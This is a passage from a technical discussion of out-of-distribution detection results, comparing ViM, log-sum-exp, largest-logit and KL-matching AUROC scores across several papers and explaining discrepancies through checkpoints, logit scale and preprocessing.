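The amount of fitting data is unlikely to explain the larger differences, since it changed ViM's results by less than a point in Yang and colleagues' test. The number of directions, D, is another possible cause, but Wang and colleagues found that ViM's results changed little over a wide range of D on BiT and ViT-B/16. The choice of outliers and the checkpoint (the exact trained weights) probably matter more.

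In the last row, from the WDiscOOD paper, log-sum-exp was close to chance on each of the six sets, with AUROCs between 48.23% and 52.33%. The network's logits still contained useful information, since the largest logit averaged 70.31% and KL matching averaged 82.94%. ViM therefore led log-sum-exp by 35 points mostly because log-sum-exp failed. ViM improved on the residual alone by only 0.9 points.

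The largest logit could have worked so much better than log-sum-exp because the network's logits were small, which would let the other 999 classes dominate the sum. Label smoothing or mixup could have shrunk the logits, but it has not been established whether Chen and colleagues' network was trained with either. Ben Ammar and colleagues also got an AUROC near 50% for log-sum-exp on a ResNet-50, so the two groups may have used the same checkpoint.

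Subtracting log-sum-exp may have helped, even though it is at chance level as a score on its own, because longer features tend to have both longer residuals and larger logits. The subtraction would then remove some of the variation in residual length that is unrelated to whether an image is an outlier. Even a weak relationship between residual length and logit size is enough for a small gain if log-sum-exp varies only slightly and so adds little noise.

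The results for ViT-B/16 also conflict. Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.11% for log-sum-exp and 94.25% for ViM, while Yang and colleagues measured 79.3% and 77.4%. Yang and colleagues used the same six outlier sets plus two harder ones, SSB-Hard and NINCO. The extra sets can't explain the whole difference, because log-sum-exp would have to average about 35% on them, far below chance. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 90.8% on NINCO with a pretrained ViT-B. The checkpoints or image preprocessing must also have differed.

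Comparing two scores within one paper removes only some of these problems. Yang and colleagues took their CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 from OpenOOD, and Ben Ammar and colleagues used a different one. On CIFAR-10 outliers, log-sum-exp was 4 points better in the first paper than in the second, yet adding the residual lowered the AUROC by similar amounts, 7.2 and 7.6 points. On house numbers, the residual raised the AUROC by 1.3 points in the first paper and 9.7 points in the second.
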